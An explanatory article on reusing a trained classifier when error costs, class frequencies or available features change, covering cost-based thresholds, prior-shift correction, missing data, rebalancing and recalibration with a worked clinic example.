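# Reusing a trained classifier when features go missing or error costs change

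## What a trained classifier takes for granted about its features and its errors

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as card payments into fraudulent and legitimate, or patients into sick and healthy. In the standard set-up, which Turney describes in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, each case is a list of features (measurements, test results, sensor readings) and belongs to one class. A learning algorithm uses past cases to produce a rule that predicts the class of new ones. Producing the rule is called training, and using it on new cases is called deployment, which may continue for years after training ends.

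During those years, a laboratory may stop offering a test, a disease may become rarer, or a missed diagnosis may turn out to do far more harm than the classifier's builders had supposed. Reusing a trained classifier means keeping its decisions good under such changes without building a new one from scratch. How far this is possible depends on what has changed and on what training had already fixed in place.

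### Scores, thresholds and error costs

Most classifiers give each case a numerical score before making any yes-or-no decision. Here the score is usually an estimated probability that the case is positive, meaning that it belongs to the class people are looking for, such as fraud or disease. A case counts as positive if its score is above a threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares the score to the chance of rain tomorrow and the decision to whether to take an umbrella. Two people who agree on the chance of rain may decide differently about the umbrella because one minds getting wet more. The library's default threshold is 0.5, which its developers warn suits few real uses. Doctors looking for tumours, for instance, may want to follow up a patient whose estimated probability of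 cancer is well below one half.

A wrong decision can be a false positive (a healthy patient treated as sick) or a false negative (a sick patient treated as healthy). The loss from each is its error cost. It need not be money: Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness. An error-cost matrix has a row for each possible decision and a column for each true class, and each cell holds the cost of that combination. If p is the probability that a patient is sick, the expected cost of treating the patient as healthy is

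p × (cost of a false negative) + (1 − p) × (cost of rightly leaving a healthy patient alone).

The expected cost of treating the patient as sick has the same form, with costs from the other row. The better decision has the lower expected cost, and the threshold is the value of p at which the two expected costs are equal. So it can be right to act as if the less probable class were true. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

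Filling in the cost matrix is harder than it looks. Elkan criticizes the one supplied with a German credit dataset, in which loan applicants will either repay or default. The matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash flow whoever the applicant is, so both entries for refusal ought to be equal. The matrix mixes baselines by counting forgone profit as the cost of 1 and lost principal as the cost of 5. Elkan shows the inconsistency by comparing two groups of four customers. A group with one customer for each combination of outcome and decision leaves the bank 4 units poorer, while four borrowers who repay leave it 4 units richer. The difference is 8 units, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

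### Two tests for one disease

A fictional clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are sick. Test A is cheap and has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8, meaning that it is positive for 80 per cent of sick patients and negative for 80 per cent of healthy ones. Test B is expensive and has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. The tests are independent given disease, so among sick patients, and likewise among healthy ones, the result of A doesn't help predict the result of B. The number of sick patients who test positive on both is therefore 200 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 144. The same kind of multiplication gives the counts for the other combinations of disease status and test results.

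| Test A | Test B | Sick | Healthy | Risk of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 144 | 16 | 0.90 |
| positive | negative | 16 | 144 | 0.10 |
| negative | positive | 36 | 64 | 0.36 |
| negative | negative | 4 | 576 | 0.007 |

The last column holds the scores an ideal classifier would give. With A alone, the four rows merge into two. Of the patients with a positive result, 160 are sick and 160 are healthy, so their risk is 0.50. Of those with a negative result, 40 are sick and 640 are healthy, so their risk is 0.06.

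With both tests and a threshold of 0.5, the clinic treats only the 160 patients in the top row. Sixteen of them are healthy, and 56 sick patients in the other rows go untreated. No other threshold gives fewer than these 72 mistakes, so 0.5 is the right choice if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad.

### What training fixes silently

Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, an assumption that is easy to overlook because nobody has to write it down. Elkan points out that the resulting classifiers implicitly use a probability threshold of 0.5.

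The scores also depend on the clinic's class frequencies. A patient with two positive results has a risk of 0.90 partly because 200 in every 1,000 patients are sick. Where the disease is rarer, the same two results mean a lower risk, even if the tests work just as well. This affects calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* gives the example that about 80 per cent of cases with a score close to 0.8 should be positive. Calibration depends on both the classifier and the population, so an unchanged classifier can lose it when the population changes.

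Training also fixes which features the classifier uses. A rule that combines A and B needs a value for each, so it cannot handle a patient who has had only A. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, note that many clinical risk models now in use require complete data. Others use imputation, which replaces missing values with estimates, but their methods may be too crude.

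Finally, the training records have gaps of their own, and whatever caused those gaps has left its mark on the model.

### Why values are missing

Statisticians sort the causes of missing values into three kinds. The scheme grew out of a 1976 paper by Rubin that defined "missing at random". But *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that Rubin's paper did not mention "missing completely at random".

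Values are missing completely at random when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on any value, recorded or not. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a literature review, gives the example of a dropped test tube and notes that such cases are rare.

Values are missing at random, a misleading name, when the chance of a gap depends only on values that are on record. Younger people may be more likely to lack a blood-pressure reading, so the missing readings tend to be lower than the recorded ones. Among patients of the same age, however, the gaps have no connection with blood pressure. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, state the condition formally. In plain notation, for every pattern of gaps that can occur,

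P(pattern | all values) = P(pattern | the values observed under that pattern).

Values are missing not at random when this equation fails, meaning that the chance that a value is missing still depends on the unobserved values even after accounting for all the recorded data. Digitale and colleagues give the example of a clinician who doesn't order a lactate test because the result will probably be normal.

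Test B can be missing in any of these three ways. If the laboratory drops tubes, B is missing completely at random. If nurses order B only after a positive A, it is missing at random, because A is on file for everyone. If a doctor skips B for patients who look well and doesn't record how they looked, it is missing not at random. Mathur and colleagues observe that applied researchers who discuss missingness often reason this way, from the causes of the gaps, although the textbook definition refers only to statistical independence.

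Whether a value counts as missing at random depends on which variables are observed. In *Prediction with Missing Data*, Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) give separate conditions for records with and without the outcome. Suppose staff skip B more often for sick patients, and skipping it depends on nothing else. In the training records, which include the diagnosis, B is missing at random. At deployment the classifier has to predict the diagnosis, which is unobserved, so the same habit makes B missing not at random. Authors also define the categories differently. Digitale and colleagues count some gaps as completely random even though they depend on recorded features, provided those features are in the model.

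A missing value can also help predict the outcome. Catoire and colleagues consider a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether a patient takes anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to list any medication, so injury is more likely when the answer is missing. Models with a missingness indicator, an extra input that records whether a feature was observed, can use this pattern. Their scores then depend partly on how one emergency department takes patient histories.

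### What changes after training

The deployment context consists of the error costs, class frequencies, available features and feature costs where people use the classifier. A feature cost is the price of obtaining one feature for one case. Any part of the deployment context can differ from what it was at training.

Error costs change when a classifier is put to a different use. A hospital may first use its scores to choose which patients to phone and later to choose which ones get surgery, even though the patients and the tests stay the same. The costs can also differ from case to case. Elkan notes that approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, and Turney notes that a misdiagnosis may cost more in an elderly patient.

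Class frequencies change when a hospital classifier moves to a general practice, where fewer patients are sick. If sick patients have the same distribution of features in both places, and healthy patients do too, the change is a prior shift. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists disease prevalence, workflow and testing protocols among the reasons medical models underperform in new settings. A new testing protocol can also change the features.

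Sometimes a feature disappears altogether. The laboratory that ran test B might close, or a software update might break the data connection that delivered its results. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* lists lost data connections among the main concerns after a hospital deploys a model.

A feature may instead remain available but at an unexpected price. Academics once had free access to 100 million tweets a month. Nieman Lab reported that after Twitter changed its terms, a $100 plan bought 10,000 tweets, and plans adequate for serious research started at $42,000 a month. A classifier that used tweets would have kept working, but each prediction would have cost more. Whether such a feature is still worth buying depends on the joint cost, which combines error cost and feature cost.

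Lastly, values can go missing at a new rate or for a new reason. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) calls this change missingness shift. In its example, a healthcare provider's count of vaccinated patients would jump overnight if its intake form began to ask about vaccination, even though no patient's health had changed.

Machine-learning researchers study other changes too. The taxonomy in *Reframing in context* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Usó and colleagues, 2016) includes changes in the level of detail, such as when a model of city-level sales has to forecast sales for a whole country, and changes in the task, such as when cases of a new class appear.

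### Retraining, revision and reframing

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues find it surprisingly common for people to apply a classifier unaltered in a new context, without regard to the class frequencies there. They distinguish three better approaches.

Retraining builds a new model for the new context, either from the original training data or from data gathered at deployment. It works with any type of model, but the original data may be lost or too large for the hardware in use, or may never have existed, as when experts wrote the model's rules by hand. Data from deployment may be scarce or may lack labels, the true classes that a learning algorithm learns from. For example, a clinic that has just adopted a classifier has patients and test results, but may not know for months which patients were sick.

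Maguedong Djoumessi (2013), in *Model Reframing by Feature Context Change*, points out that each case may have its own set of missing features and its own costs. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so ten features could require 1,024 models, even without accounting for differences in cost. Training each model only on cases where the features it uses were recorded can also bias it.

Revision keeps the existing model and patches or extends the parts that no longer fit. It is suitable when the relation between features and classes has changed. Rules and linear models are easier to revise than neural networks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider revision poorly suited to a change in costs, because the model is still correct and only the way it is applied has to change.

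Reframing adapts how people apply an existing model to a new context, without retraining it. The adaptation can happen in three places:

- Output reframing leaves the model alone and changes what happens to its scores, for instance by moving the threshold.
- Input reframing changes the data before they reach the model. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues imagine a classifier from a city where most people buy ice cream above 18°C, which has to work in a city where they do so only above 25°C. Subtracting 7 from each temperature in the second city is enough.
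- Structural reframing adjusts the model's internals by a fixed procedure, such as pruning a decision tree (a model made of successive yes-or-no questions) to suit a new cost matrix.

Changing only the inputs or outputs has a practical advantage, because the model can stay a black box and earlier validation of it still holds. Structural reframing is harder to distinguish from revision. It starts from the same general model each time and adjusts it to the context, whereas revisions accumulate in the model.

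Reusing a classifier works better if its builders planned for it. A classifier that returns probabilities, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call a versatile model, can serve many contexts, whereas one that returns only "sick" or "healthy" leaves little to adjust.

Somebody also has to know or estimate the new context. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) describes Economy-γ, a method that decides when to stop waiting for more data and classify. It is trained without any costs. Users supply the error-cost matrix and the delay cost at deployment, so the method can handle drifting costs if someone keeps the figures up to date. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that some changes of context are impossible to anticipate, express as parameters or infer from the data.

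## Changing the decision threshold when error costs change

When only the error costs change, the threshold has to move, and a short calculation gives its new position.

### From costs to a threshold

Write cFP for the cost of a false positive and cFN for the cost of a false negative, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient who is sick with probability p, the expected cost is then (1 − p) × cFP with treatment and p × cFN without it. Treatment is therefore the cheaper choice when

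p × cFN > (1 − p) × cFP,

which rearranges to

p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

With equal error costs the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, it is 1/5.

Correct decisions are seldom free, since treatment costs money even when the patient needs it. Elkan derives the threshold for a matrix with all four costs. If cTP is the cost of treating a sick patient and cTN the cost of leaving a healthy one alone, the clinic should treat when

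p > (cFP − cTN) / [(cFP − cTN) + (cFN − cTP)].

The threshold depends only on differences between costs. cFP − cTN is the extra cost of misclassifying a healthy patient, and cFN − cTP is the extra cost of misclassifying a sick one. Any amount the clinic pays for a sick patient regardless of its decision cancels out, and so does the choice of currency.

Suppose treatment costs 1 per patient and leaving a sick patient untreated costs 5. Treating a healthy patient then costs 1 more than not treating them, and leaving a sick patient untreated costs 4 more than treating them. The threshold is therefore 0.2, the same as when a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 4 and correct decisions are free. The clinic's total bill is 200 higher, one unit for each sick patient, but no decision changes.

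The formula applies only when mistakes cost more than correct decisions. If treating healthy patients cost no more than leaving them untreated, and sick patients still benefited from treatment, the clinic should treat everyone.

### What the clinic saves

The table gives the results for the clinic's 1,000 patients as the threshold falls and more groups qualify for treatment. A false alarm costs 1 throughout.

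| Patients treated | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive on both tests | 56 | 16 | 72 | 240 |
| also those positive on B only | 20 | 80 | 100 | 160 |
| also those positive on A only | 4 | 224 | 228 | 240 |
| everyone | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

When a miss costs 4, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the clinic's total cost from 240 to 160. The saving comes entirely from the 100 patients who are positive on B only, whose risk is 0.36. Leaving them untreated results in 36 misses at a cost of 144, while treating them results in 64 false alarms at a cost of 64.

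The clinic needs only a rough estimate of the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Treating the B-only group lowers the expected cost if a miss costs more than 64/36, or about 1.8, times as much as a false alarm. For the A-only group, the ratio must exceed 144/16, or 9. Any ratio between these two values leads to the same decisions. Most classifiers give a finer range of scores, so a small error in the cost ratio will change some decisions, but only for patients near the threshold, for whom treating and not treating have almost the same expected cost.

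### When the disease becomes rarer

A change in class frequencies alters the probabilities themselves. If it is a pure prior shift, the clinic can correct the scores without touching the model. The correction is simplest in odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

If prevalence falls from 20 to 5 per cent, the prior odds (the odds of disease before any test) fall from 1/4 to 1/19, so the clinic multiplies every patient's odds by 4/19, or about 0.21. A patient positive on B only, who had a risk of 0.36 and odds of 0.5625, now has odds of about 0.118 and a risk of about 0.11. With a threshold of 0.2, this patient no longer qualifies for treatment. A patient positive on both tests still qualifies, because their risk falls only from 0.90 to 0.65.

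Per 1,000 patients at the new prevalence, the B-only group contains 9 sick people and 76 healthy ones. If the clinic kept treating this group, its total cost would be 115, compared with 75 using the corrected scores. The clinic could make the same decisions as with the corrected scores by keeping the original scores and raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.54.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

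Whether prior shift is a fair assumption depends largely on whether the class causes the features or the features cause the class. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, find it reasonable in many clinical settings, where the features reflect an underlying disease that is more common in some populations than in others. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call the same assumption label shift. They contrast it with covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but the risk for any given set of features stays the same. Under covariate shift the old scores are still right, and the correction would make them wrong. In their example, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic, so a model that treats this chance as constant will go wrong.

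### Estimating prevalence without diagnoses

The correction requires the new prevalence. Until diagnoses come in, the clinic can estimate it from the new test results and the error rates it measured earlier. The rule "treat patients who are positive on both tests" catches 72 per cent of sick patients and wrongly includes 2 per cent of healthy ones. If the unknown prevalence is π, the share of all patients who meet the rule is

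0.72 × π + 0.02 × (1 − π).

Suppose 55 of the next 1,000 patients meet it. Setting the expression equal to 0.055 gives π = 0.05.

Saerens and colleagues describe this calculation as the standard procedure of their day. Lipton and colleagues proved that it converges on the true class frequencies under three conditions: the change is a prior shift, every class that occurs at deployment also occurred in training, and the classifier's error rates give the equations a unique solution. With two classes, the last condition only requires the rule to pick out sick patients at a different rate from healthy ones. The scores need not be calibrated and the classifier can be rather inaccurate, but the estimate gets noisier as the two rates approach each other. In the clinic, any chance error in the share of patients who meet the rule is divided by 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70. With 1,000 patients, the estimate of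 5 per cent therefore has a standard error of about one percentage point.

Saerens and colleagues proposed estimating the new prevalence from the scores instead of from yes-or-no decisions. Their method is a case of the EM algorithm, which fits statistical models when some of the data are hidden, as the diagnoses are here. The clinic starts from the old prevalence and averages the scores of its new patients. This average becomes its new estimate of the prevalence. The clinic then corrects every score to match that estimate, averages again, and repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. If the new patients' results occur in exactly the proportions expected at 5 per cent prevalence, the successive estimates are 20, 10.2, 7.2, 6.1 and 5.5 per cent, approaching 5.

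To test the method, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with equal numbers in two classes, then applied it to test sets in which the first class made up from 10 to 90 per cent. When the true figure was 10 per cent, the EM estimate averaged 14.7 per cent over ten runs, and the older calculation averaged 18.1. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent, compared with the 94.0 that the true frequencies would have given. A statistical test for whether the class frequencies had changed gave the right answer in every run at both 10 and 50 per cent.

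*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts both approaches as the state of the art and cites evidence that EM performs best, provided the scores are calibrated first. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) adds some theoretical support for EM. It starts from estimators designed to withstand errors in the assumptions and finds that they coincide with the maximum-likelihood estimate, which EM is used to find.

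With either approach, some other changes can look like a change in prevalence. If a faulty batch of test B begins to give false positives, more patients will be positive on both tests and the estimated prevalence will rise, even though no more patients are ill. The clinic can catch some of these faults by checking whether all four combinations of results occur about as often as the estimated prevalence implies. A modest sample of confirmed diagnoses would be a better check.

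### Costs that differ from case to case

A single threshold is enough only if every false positive costs the same and every false negative does too. Card payments are an obvious exception. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance to the customer. Approving a payment of x dollars earns the bank 2 per cent of x if the payment is legitimate and loses all of x if it is fraudulent. Putting these figures into the four-cost formula, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

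(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The fraud probability above which the bank should refuse a payment is 0.40 for $10, 0.15 for $100 and below 0.04 for $1,000. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment that has a 95 per cent chance of being legitimate. The model is the same for every payment, and only the last step of the calculation uses the payment's size.

A bank knows the size of each payment before it decides, but in other applications the costs are as uncertain as the classes. Elkan (2001) notes in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, a posting about his work with Bianca Zadrozny, that one then has to learn separate estimators for the probability and the cost.

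Flores and colleagues point out that a classifier with one fixed threshold needs accurate probabilities only around that threshold. With case-specific costs, the bank's thresholds run from about 0.02 to nearly 0.5, so it needs accurate probabilities across that whole range.

### Several classes and the option to defer

With more than two classes there is no single threshold, but the same rule applies. Lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, give the rule as choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. A decision's expected cost is its average cost across the possible true classes, weighted by the probability of each class.

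Suppose a patient has a 60 per cent chance of being healthy, a 30 per cent chance of an infection and a 10 per cent chance of cancer. Overlooking cancer costs 10 and any other mistake costs 1. The expected cost is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 for deciding "healthy", 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 for "infection" and 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for "cancer". The doctor should therefore decide "cancer", even though it is the least probable of the three.

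*Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates* (O'Brien, Gupta and Gray, 2008) describes the many-class counterpart of a threshold as a division of the space of possible class probabilities into regions, one for each decision. Some regions may be empty. Elkan notes that there is never a reason to choose a decision if some other decision costs no more whatever the true class. In practice, the cost matrix is hard to fill in, because three classes have six kinds of mistake and ten classes have ninety.

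The same reasoning covers a decision that corresponds to no class at all, such as referring the patient to a specialist. Suppose a referral costs d and always leads to the right treatment. The clinic should refer when d is smaller than the expected cost of treating, (1 − p) × cFP, and also smaller than the expected cost of leaving the patient alone, p × cFN. Both hold when

d / cFN < p < 1 − d / cFP.

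The classifier now uses two thresholds and refers cases whose predicted probability falls between them. If both types of error cost 1 and referral costs d, it refers a case whenever the more probable class has a probability below 1 − d, a policy known as Chow's rule.

In the clinic, a miss costs 4, a false alarm costs 1 and a referral costs 0.3, so the two thresholds are 0.075 and 0.70. Patients with two positive results are still treated, and those with two negative results still go home. The 260 patients whose tests disagree are referred to the specialist, which costs 78. The remaining false alarms cost 16 and the four remaining misses cost another 16, for a total of 110, compared with 160 without referral. If a referral cost 0.5, only the B-only group would be worth referring, and above 0.64 no group would be. If specialists also make mistakes, the clinic should add the expected cost of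 those mistakes to the referral cost d.

### Building the costs into training instead

The clinic can also account for costs by changing the training data so that the default threshold of 0.5 becomes the right one. It can give more weight to cases with higher error costs (reweighting), or it can delete or duplicate cases (resampling). Elkan proved that multiplying the number of negative training cases by t / (1 − t) makes an algorithm that uses a threshold of 0.5 behave as if its threshold were t.

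For t = 0.2 the factor is 1/4, so the clinic would keep its 200 sick patients and a random 200 of the 800 healthy ones. The B-only group would then have 36 sick patients and 16 healthy ones, for a score of 0.69, and the A-only group would have a score of 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 on these scores selects the same patients as a threshold of 0.2 on the original scores. But the clinic has discarded 600 records, and its classifier now gives a score of 0.69 to people whose risk is 0.36. If the cost of a miss changes again, the clinic has to retrain the model or correct the distorted scores.

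With an ideal classifier, changing the class proportions in the training data leads to the same decisions as changing the threshold afterwards. Any reason to prefer changing the training data must therefore come from how real algorithms behave, and Elkan argued that doing so has little effect on two common kinds. Bayesian classifiers model each class separately, so changing the class proportions affects only the estimated base rates. Decision trees are split using criteria that are almost unaffected by class proportions, although the usual pruning methods are very sensitive to them. He recommended training on the data as given, leaving trees unpruned, and applying the costs afterwards.

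#### Cost-sensitive boosting

Between 1997 and 2016, researchers proposed many ways of adding costs to AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm. Boosting trains a long series of weak classifiers, each focused on the cases that the previous ones got wrong, and combines them in a weighted vote. *Cost-sensitive boosting algorithms* (Nikolaou, Edakunni and colleagues, 2016) compared 15 methods on 18 datasets at 21 cost ratios, from 100:1 to 1:100, and repeated each comparison 30 times.

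Nikolaou and colleagues found that three methods performed best once their scores were calibrated. One reweights the training data, one alters the training algorithm, and one is plain AdaBoost with a shifted threshold. None clearly beat the others when all three used the same number of weak classifiers. The researchers recommended the shifted threshold because it was the only method in the comparison that needs no retraining when the cost ratio changes.

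Calibration used up a third of the training data. At equal error costs, calibrated AdaBoost did slightly worse on average than some rivals, although the difference was barely detectable on most datasets. Its advantage grew as the costs became more unequal, and was clearest on large datasets. Unlike much of the later work, this study scored methods by the cost of their mistakes, so its evidence on the question is unusually direct, though it covers only one family of algorithms.

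#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly test rebalancing as a remedy for rare classes rather than unequal costs, but the operation is the same. The methods they test include deleting common cases (undersampling), duplicating rare ones (oversampling), and SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones.

In medicine, there is fairly strong evidence against rebalancing the classes. In *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025) ran simulations that varied the sample size, number of predictors and event rate. In every scenario, models trained without rebalancing were at least as well calibrated as rebalanced models. The rebalanced models overestimated risk, and recalibration didn't always fix them.

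In *Tipping the Balance*, Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten real clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without rebalancing to equal class sizes. They used the AUC to measure how well each model ranks patients. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. Rebalancing lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4 per cent of participants had, undersampling left one model's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. The exception was a model for low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but again made the probabilities much worse.

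Koch Andersen and colleagues conclude that moving the threshold can typically reproduce any gains from rebalancing. They did not compare the two methods by cost, but the AUC figures support their conclusion. The AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, so if rebalancing leaves it unchanged, the model probably separates sick patients from healthy ones no better than before, and a higher detection rate at a threshold of 0.5 is little more than what lowering the threshold would have achieved.

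The harm from rebalancing depends on the method. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the average gap between stated and observed frequencies on five datasets. It was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. The worst case was a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, where undersampling left only about 50 cases to train on. Liu also found that the prior-shift correction repairs the scores after undersampling but not after SMOTE. The correction assumes that only the class frequencies have changed, which is true of random deletion, but SMOTE's artificial cases also change what a typical member of the rare class looks like. Recalibration on held-out data worked for SMOTE in Liu's experiments.

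The best evidence for rebalancing comes from Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*. Across 45 tasks, 30 of them synthetic, tuning the threshold on held-out data raised the F1 score by an average of 0.059 over the default threshold of 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that get flagged. Adding SMOTE to the tuned threshold increased the average gain to 0.076, but the median gain was 0.026 with or without SMOTE. The averages for each type of model explain why only the overall average changed.

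| Model | Gain in F1 from tuning the threshold | Gain from SMOTE plus tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Small neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |

For three of the four models, tuning the threshold alone did better than SMOTE. SMOTE did better on average only because of the neural network, where its advantage was large enough that rebalancing is worth trying with such a model. The comparison would be worth repeating with real error costs, because F1 doesn't correspond to any fixed costs for a miss and a false alarm, and a clinic that knows those costs would not use F1 to choose its threshold.

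## When a new threshold does not work

Moving the threshold helps only if the scores are accurate near the new threshold. Suppose the clinic's classifier gives a score of 0.15 to patients who are positive only on B, although 36 per cent of them are sick. At a threshold of 0.5 this error does no harm, because the clinic would leave these patients untreated at either 0.15 or 0.36. When the cost of a miss rises to 4, the clinic lowers its threshold to 0.2. It would now treat the B-only group if their score were correct, but at 0.15 they remain untreated, and the total cost is 240 instead of 160.

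### Errors that were harmless at the old costs

Overconfidence, meaning scores that are too close to 0 or 1, can produce this error. In one simple form, the classifier multiplies every patient's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by the same factor. A factor of 3 cubes the odds, so the B-only group's odds fall from 0.5625 to 0.178, a score of 0.15. Odds of 1 stay at 1 whatever the factor, so no score crosses 0.5, and the classifier's accuracy at that threshold does not reveal the problem. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) works through a medical screening example with the same factor. A miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the threshold should be 1/3, but overconfidence turns a risk of 0.40 into a score of 0.229, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 1/3 gains nothing.

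The price of a wrong decision depends on how far the patient's true risk p is from the threshold t. If correct decisions are free, the extra cost per patient is

|p − t| × (cFP + cFN).

For the B-only group this is 0.16 × 5 = 0.8, or 80 for the 100 patients, which is the difference between 240 and 160. An error in a score doesn't change the decision if the score and the true risk are on the same side of the threshold, so accuracy matters most around the thresholds the clinic may use. Calibration alone doesn't make scores useful, as Flores and colleagues point out. If the clinic gave all 1,000 patients a score of 0.2, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help it choose whom to treat.

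### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration leaves the classifier unchanged and fits a correction to its scores. This requires held-out cases, meaning cases with known diagnoses that were not used in training. There are three common methods.

**Platt scaling** fits a logistic regression with the score as its only input. Applied to log-odds, the correction is

corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b.

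The clinic takes the scores of its held-out patients, finds the a and b that make their actual diagnoses most probable, and applies the formula to every new patient. If a is below 1, the formula pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and b raises or lowers all of them. If a is fixed at 1, the method multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, as the correction for a change in prevalence does.

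**Temperature scaling** fits only one number, the temperature T, and divides the log-odds by it. In the clinic's case T = 3 undoes the overconfidence and restores the B-only group's score to 0.36. But a score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5, so temperature scaling can't repair a classifier whose scores are all too high.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes the usual algorithm, Pool Adjacent Violators. It starts with the observed frequency of disease at each score, merges neighbouring pairs where the higher score has the lower frequency, and repeats this until the frequency never falls as the score rises.

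Suppose the clinic has only 50 held-out patients. None of the 29 with two negative results is sick. Of the 8 who are positive on A only, 2 are sick (0.25). Of the 5 who are positive on B only, 1 is sick (0.20). Of the 8 who are positive on both, 7 are sick. The classifier scores the B-only group higher than the A-only group even though a smaller fraction of it is sick, so isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both a score of 3/13, or 0.23. With a threshold of 0.2, the clinic would now treat both groups, and its cost per 1,000 patients would be 240, no better than before recalibration.

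Isotonic regression can fit chance variation like this, so it needs more data than the other two methods. Scikit-learn's guide to calibration recommends it only with more than about 1,000 cases. Temperature scaling needs the fewest cases because it estimates a single number, but it corrects the fewest kinds of error. For the clinic's decisions, the number of held-out patients near the new threshold matters more than the total.

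If the classifier ranks patients correctly, the clinic can skip recalibration and choose the threshold that gives the lowest total cost on the held-out patients. With the overconfident scores, any threshold between 0.0014 and 0.15 separates the B-only group from the A-only group. The clinic would have to repeat the search each time the costs change, whereas recalibrated scores work for any costs.

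#### When the data shift

A correction learned from one population can be wrong for another. If prevalence falls after the clinic recalibrates, the corrected scores will be too high. Other changes in the data can also make scores unreliable. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested neural networks on increasingly distorted data and found that good calibration on data like the training data did not guarantee good calibration after a shift. As the shift grew, temperature scaling gave worse calibration than ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks.

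The problem persists with newer models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) had language models answer trivia questions only when a recalibrated estimate of their chance of being right exceeded a threshold. When Moon calibrated on questions from the evaluation sets and set the threshold at 0.5, this policy clearly beat a prompt that simply told the models to answer or abstain. At 0.75, its advantage was uncertain. When Moon calibrated on one question set, TriviaQA, and tested on another, PopQA, the policy did worse than the simple prompt at 0.75. A clinic that recalibrates should therefore use data from its own recent patients and recheck the correction as new diagnoses come in.

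### When the model is too simple

Platt scaling and temperature scaling keep patients in the same order when the slope is positive, and isotonic regression can change the order only by adding ties. If the order is wrong for the new costs, none of these methods will help.

Suppose the clinic uses a checklist that gives one point for each positive test. Patients with two points have a risk of 0.90, those with one point 0.20 and those with none 0.007. The clinic can use these risks as perfectly calibrated scores. At equal costs it treats patients with two points and makes 72 mistakes, the fewest possible. When a miss costs 4, no threshold on the checklist works well. Treating only patients with two points costs 240, and so does treating those with one point too. An even simpler rule, treating everyone who is positive on B, costs 160. That rule makes 100 mistakes to the checklist's 72, so training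 for accuracy would not have produced it.

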